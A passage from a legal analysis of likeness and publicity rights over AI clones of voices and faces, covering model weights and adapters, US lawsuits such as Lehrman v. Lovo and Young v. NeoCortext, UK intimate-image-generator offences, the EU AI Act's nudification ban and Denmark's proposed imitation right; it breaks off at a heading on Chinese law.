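The opposing view is that weights record a great deal of human expression. An essay in Lawfare argues that large language models have a "clear claim" to be pure speech because of their contents and how people make them. The same argument could apply to an image model, whose developer chooses millions of captioned pictures and publishes the result for others to study and change. It is less persuasive for the singer's adapter because, although the hobbyist chose the photographs, people download the file to make pictures of the singer, and hardly anyone studies it for the hobbyist's ideas.

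The hobbyist has a better argument, which is that people use models to make pictures, many of which are protected speech. This argument does not depend on whether the weights themselves are expressive. A law against selling cameras would restrict photography even though a camera is not a message. Rozenshtein concedes that restrictions on weights might violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But he adds that most people use models through hosted services and do not need the weights. That answer is less convincing for adapters, because a hosted service may refuse to depict a real person at all, and a satirist may then have no practical way to make a realistic parody without an adapter.

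The singer also takes a risk by claiming that the adapter contains her likeness. If a court agrees, the file looks more like a portrait, and the hobbyist can claim the protection that portraits receive. She might still win under *Comedy III*, since the adapter is meant to produce a literal likeness. But she can avoid the problem by relying on a tool provision, which treats the adapter as a device.

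### Which standard would a tool provision face?

A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to Tennessee's tool provision if the hobbyist challenged it. The provision restricts a file because of what it does, as the order in *Corley* did, and the state has an important interest in protecting people from unauthorised imitation. The provision also leaves general-purpose models available. Suing over individual pictures is a poor substitute for the provision, because the singer may never find the people who made them.

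However, the hobbyist has a serious argument for strict scrutiny. DeCSS unlocked DVDs regardless of what the film was about, but Tennessee's provision depends on whether a tool's pictures show a particular person, so a judge might conclude that it regulates content. In that case, the singer's ability to sue over the pictures would count against the law because it is a less restrictive alternative. The state would also have trouble justifying why the law covers an adapter that people use mostly for satire.

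A current case in Minnesota raises much the same dispute. In May 2026 the state enacted a ban on nudification tools, with one vote against it. xAI, the company behind the Grok image generator, sued in July, days before the law took effect. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports that xAI called the law a content-based ban on "the tools of visual expression". According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages On*, xAI said the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers.

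In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the law regulates conduct, since it concerns whether a tool can have a certain feature. It cited a 2026 Third Circuit decision about computer code for 3D-printing guns. By the state's account, the plaintiff lost because it had not alleged that the code was expressive. The state also argued that a company has no free-speech interest of its own when it makes a tool for other people's speech.

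That last argument goes too far. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The plaintiff there was a newspaper, as the state points out, but a ban on selling ink to newspapers would restrict the press just as much if the ink company sued.

On 4 September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He relied partly on xAI's delay of almost three months and found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

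A later ruling on that question might still do little to clarify how the law applies to downloads. According to the state's brief, the law exempts services that require technical skill from the user. A hobbyist could argue that this exemption covers an adapter that a user must load into other software, whereas Grok needs only a typed request.

### Performers and civil liberties groups

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sees replicas mainly as a threat to its members' work. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, its president, Fran Drescher, warned that performers were "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that the First Amendment does not automatically put the media's speech above the rights of the person depicted, and that courts balance the two. *Zacchini* supports his argument. The RIAA, which represents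 record companies, also backs the NO FAKES Act, which would give a company with an exclusive recording contract its own interest in stopping a clone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more worried about how rights holders would use such a law. Tuccille (2025), in *Heavy-Handed Legislation Targets AI-Generated Replicas of Voices and Images*, quotes its complaint that the 2025 bill's tool provisions would give rights holders "veto power on innovation". The current bill protects suppliers of general-purpose tools, so "veto" overstates its legal effect on them, though the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage a small developer. Tuccille also quotes Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries, who objected to earlier bills because they listed permitted uses instead of adopting copyright's flexible fair-use test. A fixed list is easier to follow but may not cover new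 kinds of art.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) has focused on political speech. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed in the AB 2655 appeal, compares fear of deepfakes to earlier fears of the printing press and the telegraph. It argues that platforms forced to remove false depictions of politicians would suppress protected speech. The brief does not address the right of publicity, but its objection would also apply if a governor used a replica law against a critic's video. The performers' best examples concern lost work, and a law limited to replicas that compete with a performer would address most of FIRE's concerns. The NO FAKES Act is broader because it gives the same right to everyone, including politicians.

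### Why laws on sexual images and fraud are safer

If the stranger used the singer's cloned voice to trick a fan into sending money, the First Amendment would offer no defence. Fraud requires a deception that somebody relies on and that causes a loss, so a fraud law does not cover a convincing but harmless fake. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection merely because the speaker knows it is false, and Mendez relied on that case when he refused to treat AB 2839 as a fraud law.

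Laws on sexual images have a different advantage because some of these images are obscene or depict children, and the Constitution does not protect those. Minnesota argues in its brief that non-consensual sexual images of adults are also unprotected, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020), but the Minnesota Supreme Court did not hold that. It upheld a law against sharing private sexual images because the law survived strict scrutiny. That ruling may be more useful to legislators, since it shows that a carefully limited law can pass the hardest constitutional test.

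*Casillas* involved real images, and a court might find that a fake invades the singer's privacy less because it reveals nothing true about her body. She would answer that a realistic fake humiliates her in much the same way, and that critics rarely need one to make a point. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought that Minnesota's nudification law would be much easier to defend than California's election law, which restricted political speech.

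A general replica right covers many more kinds of speech, including songs, films and political jokes, and often applies without proof that anyone lost money or believed the fake. It must therefore rely on exceptions to protect legitimate uses. A satirist might win under an exception but would still have to pay a lawyer to argue that it applies.

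## Who has been sued over cloned voices and faces, and with what result?

Voice actors, broadcasters, musicians and a reality television contestant have sued companies over AI-made copies of their voices or faces. Most of the rulings came at an early stage, when the judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it describes something unlawful. Several plaintiffs have got past that stage with right-of-publicity claims. Collecting money may be harder, since the company in the most detailed of these rulings went into liquidation less than a year later.

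### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors. By their account, anonymous buyers approached them in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Sage's buyer paid her $400 for "test scripts for radio ads" and told her that nobody outside the company would hear them. Lehrman's buyer paid $1,200 and promised in writing to use the recordings only for research. Lehrman's buyer worked for Lovo, which sold subscriptions to a text-to-speech program, and the actors allege that Sage's buyer was one of Lovo's founders.

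In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode that seemed to be narrated by Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow", apparently its default voice, and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played part of Sage's real recording beside the clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available.

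In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal trial court in Manhattan let some of the plaintiffs' claims proceed and dismissed others.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | "Voice" in the statute includes a digital clone of a living person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it could not give |
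| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| Copyright in the recording Lovo played to promote itself | Survived | Lovo copied Sage's actual recording |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for what the clones produced | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not forbid a new recording that imitates it |
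| Federal false endorsement | Dismissed | The actors' voices were the service they sold, not a brand attached to it |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly described the voices as clones |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | The fraud claim repeated the contract claim, and New York's publicity statute displaces most of the others |

Lovo's main argument against the publicity claim was that section 50-f, New York's law on digital replicas of dead performers, showed that the older statute did not cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had held in *Lohan v. Take-Two* (2018) that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the older statute. The legislature therefore had no need to mention living people in section 50-f. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

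The invented names did not help Lovo either, because the actors alleged that it had copied their whole voices, not just a few traits. A hobbyist who called the singer's adapter "blonde vocalist 3" could expect the same result in New York. But the actors could easily allege a commercial purpose because Lovo sold subscriptions, while the singer would still find that difficult if the adapter were uploaded for free.

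New York's time limit could also be a problem for the singer. A plaintiff must sue under section 51 within one year of the defendant first publishing the offending material. Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued, but Oetken let the claim continue because Lovo's program kept producing new recordings in their voices, which might count as republication. A hobbyist who uploaded an adapter could argue that the case is different, since the file stays the same after the upload and strangers make the new pictures on their own computers. New York courts do not restart the one-year period when copies of an original edition circulate later. The singer might therefore lose her section 51 claim a year after the upload, even if people were still downloading the file.

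The false endorsement ruling is less of a threat to her. Oetken drew on an earlier appeals court ruling that photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar identified the calendar's contents, not who had made or approved it. He also worried that if voices themselves were trademarks, an actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. The diet-pill advertisement is different because it trades on the singer's apparent approval of a product.

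The consumer protection claim would be hard to use against someone who publishes weights. Lovo had told its subscribers that they could use the voices commercially, even though doing so might make them liable to the actors under New York law. A developer whose licence makes no promises about other people's rights has not misled its users in that way.

The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the case. On 27 May 2026, about three weeks before the hearing, Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code (*Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oetken paused the case the next day.

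Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788 in its bankruptcy petition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure can hardly include what a class of voice actors might win. The Miami Herald describes the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors may recover little or nothing. In a liquidation, a trustee sells what the company owns, which could include software that still produces the cloned voices.

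### Young v. NeoCortext

Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued over Reface, a phone app for swapping faces with celebrities in pictures and short videos. Young appeared in the app's searchable library of clips. Free swaps carried a watermark, and users had to subscribe to remove it, for $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life, according to Piracy Monitor's *Identity*. Young argued that the free pictures were "teasers" for the paid version, and that the app's maker, NeoCortext, was therefore using his likeness to sell subscriptions in violation of section 3344.

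NeoCortext tried to end the case under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants get weak lawsuits over speech dismissed early. Judge Wesley Hsu refused in September 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), in a memorandum that does not bind other courts.

The appeal judges thought it reasonable to infer that NeoCortext knew it was using Young's likeness, because he was in its library and users could search the library for specific people. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't offer a searchable library of people. A model-sharing site that lets visitors find adapters by a celebrity's name looks more like Reface, although the site's users supply the adapters, whereas NeoCortext owned the library.

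The judges also accepted that a watermark on a free picture could be advertising, as Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) explains. That supports the argument that a hobbyist's free adapter can promote a paid collection. After the appeal, Young's case returned to the trial court.

NeoCortext also raised a defence that companies have used repeatedly in these cases. Federal copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same ground, and NeoCortext argued that Young's complaint was really about the copying of television footage. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. Google has since tried a version of it, also without success.

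### Suits against larger companies

David Greene, a former host of the NPR radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google on 23 January 2026 (*Greene v. Google*, 2026). He alleges that Google used his voice without permission to develop NotebookLM, a program that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation. He is suing under section 3344 and California's common-law right of publicity, and also for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

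Google says the male voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's evidence includes a forensic analysis with 53–60% confidence that the voice was trained on his recordings. That is weak evidence, even in a civil case, where he only has to prove that his account is more likely true than not.

If Google is right about the actor, Greene is in much the same position as Bette Midler. He would have to rely on the common-law claim and show that Google deliberately imitated his voice.

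The case went to federal court, but Judge Breyer returned it to state court in July 2026. *Google suffers another legal setback* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he found copyright law did not displace Greene's claims because they concerned the voice NotebookLM produced, not the recordings Google used for training. In October, a California judge rejected Google's demurrer, a request to dismiss a complaint because it states no valid claim (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). The case can therefore proceed, but Greene has yet to prove that the voice is his.

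Breyer's distinction makes it harder to sue the developer of an open-weight model. A claim about output is safer from the copyright defence, but the developer produces no output for users. If the claim is instead about training, which the developer did carry out, the developer can argue that copyright law governs the copying of recordings.

Seven Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed proposed class actions against nine companies in May 2026, according to *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, an announcement by their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy. Capitol News Illinois lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech, among the defendants. The plaintiffs rely on a different kind of law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before it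 collects someone's voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google built its speech models from the voices of real people, including accomplished broadcast journalists. Under this theory, the wrong occurs when the company extracts the voiceprint, so the plaintiffs need not show that any product sounds like them or that anyone has used it to imitate them. This could make the Illinois Act more useful than publicity law against a developer who releases a general-purpose speech model and never learns what users do with it. The Act would not help the singer if a stranger cloned her voice from an interview clip, using a model that wasn't trained on recordings of her.

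The suit against Nvidia comes closest to the release of weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Nvidia took voiceprints from publicly available recordings, used them to create voice products and commercially distributed the models. Distribution here could mean supplying a file or selling access to a hosted model. Either way, the plaintiffs are suing over what Nvidia did with their biometric data, not over a replica of any of them.

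In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss voice actors' suits against them, as MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports. If the claims survive, lawyers will have a reason to ask how other developers of speech models, including those who publish weights, obtained their training recordings.

In November, a judge allowed Jason Isbell's right-of-publicity suit against Suno to continue, according to *Your voice is not a genre* in the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026). The ruling does not necessarily mean the judge accepted the musicians' theory that Suno encoded their identities in the model's weights.

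On 15 January 2026 the commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over Grok in a New York state court, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately. C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), an announcement by St. Clair's lawyers, says that Grok "created and disseminated" sexually explicit deepfakes of her. The claim of dissemination matters because, if Grok published the images, xAI cannot easily describe itself as the maker of a tool that other people misused. A developer could describe itself that way if a stranger had downloaded its model and produced the same images on their own computer.

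### A company, a service and revenue

Lovo, NeoCortext, Google, Suno and xAI are easier to sue because they are identifiable companies that run a service and earn money. Subscriptions help to show a commercial purpose, and a judge can order a company to stop offering a voice from its own servers. A service also keeps records, so if the podcast's producers had refused to say where their narration came from, the actors' lawyers could have asked Lovo for its customer accounts. They would have found no such account if the producers had used a speech model on their own computer.

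Open release does help plaintiffs prove what a model can produce. Oetken acknowledged that plaintiffs have difficulty pleading details about a closed program they cannot examine. The singer's lawyers could download the adapter, load it into a general-purpose model and show a judge what it produces. They could also test whether it reproduced any of the thirty photographs.

None of these plaintiffs sued a hobbyist for uploading an adapter or a site for hosting one. Getty sued Stability AI, which publishes downloadable weights, but over copyright and trade marks. The rulings on cloned voices and faces therefore help answer questions such as whether a clone counts as a "voice", but are much less useful for deciding whether supplying a file counts as using a voice.

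Suing a service also makes more financial sense than suing a hobbyist who gave away one adapter. A lawyer who represents thousands of voice actors can hope for a share of a large settlement from Google. The hobbyist may have no profits to recover and little property, and a singer who sued would have to pay her lawyers before she knew whether she could recover anything.

### Anonymous and foreign operators

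A lawsuit can go forward even when the defendant is abroad. NeoCortext, which Knowing Machines describes as a Ukrainian company, hired lawyers and fought Young's case through an appeal. A business with American subscribers has a reason to appear in court, because it could lose that market if it doesn't. Operators who expect to abandon a website and start another have less reason to appear.

ClothOff makes fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager and her parents sued its operators in federal court (Mealey's, *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn*, 2025). She alleges that a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 on an Instagram photograph of her at the beach, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

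She sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., which owns the site and, according to New Jersey 101.5, is incorporated in the British Virgin Islands. Her complaint also names two developers, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, who apparently live in Minsk. A plaintiff can sue a registered company, but the registration may not show who owns it or where it keeps its money. Because she also named the developers, she may be able to collect from them if the company has no assets.

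She must then serve the defendants by formally delivering the court papers to them. Plaintiffs usually do this abroad through the Hague Service Convention, under which a government office in the other country passes the papers on. If that fails, a federal judge may allow another method, such as email, as long as no treaty forbids it.

The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendants. Running a website that Americans can open is generally not enough, so plaintiffs look for evidence that the operators sought American customers. The New Jersey complaint includes a ClothOff advertisement from TikTok, and payment records would be stronger evidence. A hobbyist in Minsk who uploaded a free adapter would probably have left no advertisements or payment records.

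If foreign defendants never respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. To collect money held in Belarus, she would have to persuade a court there to enforce the judgment. She could also look for money or property in the United States, such as payments that an American company is holding for the site. Companies that supply the site's web address, hosting or card payments may also drop it once they learn of the judgment, even if the judgment does not name them.

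A public authority can address the same problem on a larger scale. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, in a case that Indicator calls a landmark because most earlier lawsuits targeted the people who made and shared the pictures. The city could sue without waiting for a victim who had the money and courage to do so, and it could ask a court to stop the service itself. If an undressing program runs only on the operator's servers, shutting down the site stops everyone from using it unless the operator reopens it at another address.

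If the singer sued an anonymous hobbyist in the United States, she could file against a "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the uploader's details from the model-sharing site. Judges often require evidence that the claim has substance before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The site may have only an email address and a record of the internet connection, and she would need another subpoena to get a name from either. Lehrman had an easier time identifying "User25199087", the buyer on Fiverr, because Lovo's own lawyers eventually identified that person as an employee.

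A recent Japanese case shows that a plaintiff can win on the law without getting an order to remove anything. Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for his baritone, went to court over an anonymous TikTok account with over 200,000 subscribers. The account, named "Nanami" after one of his anime characters, had used an AI clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The defence said that the voice merely sounded like his.

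On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that using an AI clone of Tsuda's voice to exploit its commercial appeal infringed his publicity rights, as Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. It was the first Japanese ruling to recognise a right to one's voice. But the court dismissed his demand that the videos be deleted, because the account had already closed. His claim concerned the videos, so the ruling did not cover the software used to produce the voice. Whoever made the videos could use the same clone elsewhere, though Tsuda would then have a strong precedent for another lawsuit.

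### Why a judgment does not bind strangers

Suppose the singer finds the hobbyist, sues, and wins both damages and an injunction, a court order to stop distributing the adapter. Only the hobbyist owes her those damages, no matter how much harm a stranger who downloaded the file has done with it.

The injunction goes a little further, because under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure it binds the hobbyist, any agents or employees, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in active concert or participation" with them. If the hobbyist asked a friend to repost the adapter and the friend knew of the order, a judge could punish both for contempt. But a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", as Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite Manufacturing v. Staff* (1930). A stranger who downloaded the file a month before the lawsuit and has never spoken to the hobbyist is not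 acting in concert with anyone, and sending the stranger a copy of the order would not change that.

The rule exists because the stranger has had no chance to be heard. One person with a copy might be making a protected parody, and another might work for the singer and have her permission. For the same reason, the singer cannot use the first judgment to prove her case against the next defendant. She can reuse her evidence about what the adapter does, but she must prove separately that the new defendant broke the law. She may have no claim at all against a stranger who only keeps the file, because section 3344 requires a commercial use and Tennessee's tool provision applies only to someone who supplies the tool.

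She could ask the judge to make the hobbyist delete every copy he has and name anyone he sent it to directly. He may have no names to give, because people normally download from the site and not from him. Elvis Presley Enterprises has asked the court in its case against Suno to order unauthorised copies destroyed, and the court could enforce such an order because Suno controls its own servers. The same order against the hobbyist would cover his computer and any accounts he still controls.

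## How do laws outside the United States treat such models?

Outside Tennessee, American likeness law barely covers files, and even Tennessee's tool provision lets the stranger keep a copy of the singer's adapter. Some other countries have acted directly against tools and files, though mostly where the images are sexual. Supplying a tool for making fake intimate pictures has been a crime in England and Wales since June 2026. The European Union's ban on AI systems of this kind took effect in December. Judges in China and India have ruled on cloned voices and faces, and a Chinese court has held a website responsible for adapters its users made.

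### Britain's rules on intimate images and undressing tools

English law gives the singer no general right to control the use of her image. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Fenty v Arcadia* (2015), after Topshop sold a T-shirt printed with a photograph of Rihanna. Rihanna still won, because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The singer could bring the same claim, called passing off, over the diet-pill advertisement, but it would be of little use against a free adapter that nobody believes she endorsed.

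The criminal law on sexual images is much stricter. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought a new offence into force on 6 February. It covers anyone who creates a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to do so. Parliament had passed the offence the year before, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says the controversy over sexualised pictures made with Grok prompted the decision to bring it into force. According to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, a reasonable belief in consent is a defence, and only magistrates' courts can try the offence.

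If the stranger lived in Leeds and made a nude picture of the singer, he would commit this offence even if he never showed the picture to anyone. The adapter he used would still be lawful to own.

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of weights. The prosecutor need not prove that anyone made a picture, only that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. The maximum sentence is three years.

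The English offence applies regardless of whom the tool depicts. It covers an adapter that undresses any woman in any photograph, which Tennessee's provision does not cover because the adapter has no "particular, identifiable individual" as its subject. An adapter can fall within the offence even though it produces nothing without a general-purpose model, because the definition includes things that facilitate the creation of such images. An adapter that the hobbyist offers for ordinary portraits of the singer is probably outside the offence, although nude preview images on its download page could change that.

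Consent matters less here than in a likeness claim. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), which discusses the amendments that created the offence, explains that the offence would cover AI models whether or not people used them with consent. The two ministers also said they were targeting designers and suppliers rather than users, which explains why possession is not an offence under this section.

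The ban is harder to apply to general-purpose models. While the government was planning it, SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, worried that the ban would cover only tools "designed exclusively" for undressing people, so suppliers could avoid it by adding other features. The enacted text does not include the word "exclusively", and a reasonable person can look past a supplier's description of its product. But a general-purpose model is not obviously supplied for making intimate images, even if thousands of people misuse it.

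A developer who is charged can defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Unlike a company that runs a hosted service, a developer of open weights can do very little after release, and a prosecutor might argue that keeping the weights private was itself a reasonable step. If a court accepted that argument, open release would be an offence for any model that met the first part of the test, which Parliament probably did not intend. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance, which cannot settle the point for a court.

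### How a possession offence differs from a likeness claim

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to possess a "CSA image-generator", as well as to make, adapt or supply one. The term covers anything made or adapted to create, or help create, child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The official text still marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. Part 5 of the Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

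The words "made or adapted for use" suggest that the developer of a general-purpose model would not commit the offence just because a criminal could misuse the model. Someone who retrained a copy to produce abuse images would commit it, and so would anyone who kept that copy and had cause to suspect what it was. A person who received the file without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

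Section 72 applies even when there is no identifiable victim or finished picture, and nobody's permission can make the file lawful. The singer's claim, by contrast, requires that somebody used an identifiable person's face or voice without permission, and she can license the use or decide not to sue. Under Section 72, a prosecutor has to meet the criminal standard of proof, but the police can search for the file and seize the computer that holds it.

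A possession offence, unlike an injunction against the hobbyist, would bind everyone in the country who held a copy from the day it took effect, without anyone having to sue them separately. The police would still have to find the copies, which would be difficult because outsiders can't see what is stored on a private disk.

Banning possession of a model also makes research riskier, because safety testers may need to hold the models that the law forbids. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organisations possess image-generators for purposes such as testing. An approval scheme is tolerable when hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own the file, but it would be much harder to defend for an adapter that imitates a singer, which has lawful uses.

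South Korea also has a possession offense, but it covers the pictures. Bailie reports that possessing, buying, saving or watching a sexually explicit deepfake there carries up to three years in prison, and creating one carries up to seven. A Korean user who kept an adapter but no pictures would not fit that description.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers deepfakes in general and requires people who use an AI system to make one to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works, and it does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the disclosure duty kept its starting date of 2 August 2026 when lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act.

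Article 50(2) also requires whoever puts the system on the market (the provider) to mark its output in a format that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

These duties require disclosing that the content is fake, but they don't require the consent of the person it depicts. The stranger would comply with Article 50 if he labelled the diet-pill advertisement as AI-generated, even if the singer had not agreed to appear in it.

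Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5, which lists forbidden practices, or Article 50, which contains the deepfake rules.

It is harder to say whether a file of weights is an "AI system." Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the EU AI Act, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer who publishes weights together with a program for running them has probably released a system, but a hobbyist who uploads only an adapter can reasonably argue that he has not.

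The same distinction affects the EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, did not include a ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

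The EU AI Act's ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular use. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

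Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to make such material. Even without that intention, it breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

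The EU ban is broader than anything in American likeness law because it covers foreseeable outcomes, so it can apply to a general-purpose model whose developer never intended to build an undressing tool. Tennessee's provision and the NO FAKES Act apply to such a developer only if the model meets a test of purpose or marketing. In Europe, a developer whose image system readily produces nude pictures of real people has to show what it did to prevent them.

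The lawmakers considered open releases. Their recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. A provider must account for foreseeable ways to bypass these safeguards without "significant technical modification". A filter that ships as separate code and that users can remove by deleting a line or two would probably fail that standard. If a user has to train a new adapter to restore what the developer removed from the data, the developer can more plausibly call the modification significant, although such training is now quick and cheap.

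When a provider learns that people are getting around its safeguards, it must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital mentions open-source release as a factor. A developer therefore should not have to recall downloaded files, which it cannot do, though it could reasonably have to publish a safer version.

A hobbyist who uploads an adapter for free and earns nothing from it may also fall outside the AI Act, which defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays. A company that gives away weights to win customers meets that definition. If the hobbyist does not, any case against him would have to be brought under national criminal law.

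The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines could clarify whether the ban covers bare weights and adapters. Even the widest reading of the ban would not help the singer against the diet-pill picture, because she is fully dressed in it. She would do better with data protection law, since the European Data Protection Board has already described a model tuned to mimic one person's voice as containing personal data.

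### Denmark's proposed right against imitations

Denmark has proposed a right to object to imitations of one's appearance or voice, covering ordinary fakes as well as sexual ones. The government announced the plan in the summer of 2025 and promoted it while holding the rotating presidency of the EU Council, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The right would be part of the Copyright Act, and newspapers abroad often misreported it as giving Danes copyright in their own faces.

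Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* explains that section 65a of the draft would forbid making realistic digital imitations of an artist's performance available to the public without the artist's consent, until 50 years after the artist's death. Section 73a would protect everyone else's personal, physical characteristics in much the same way, with an exception for satire, parody and social criticism. Another clause extends section 73a to foreign nationals, so the singer could rely on it without having lived in Denmark.

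The proposal covers outputs but not the tools that make them. It forbids making a realistic imitation of someone available, and a file of model weights produces one only when somebody runs it. The singer could object to the preview images on the adapter's download page, but to stop the download itself she would need a Danish court to follow the Munich judges, who treated a model as a copy of the songs it could reproduce. Merely keeping the adapter, or making pictures with it privately, would not violate the draft.

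A person depicted in a deepfake should not expect much money under Denmark's proposal. It creates no specific right to compensation and leaves that to the country's general civil rules, according to *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes*.

The Danish draft was to take effect on 1 July 2026. A month before that date, IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described it as a draft and reported that the European Commission had sent comments on it in February.

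### Chinese law and the Ultraman adapters

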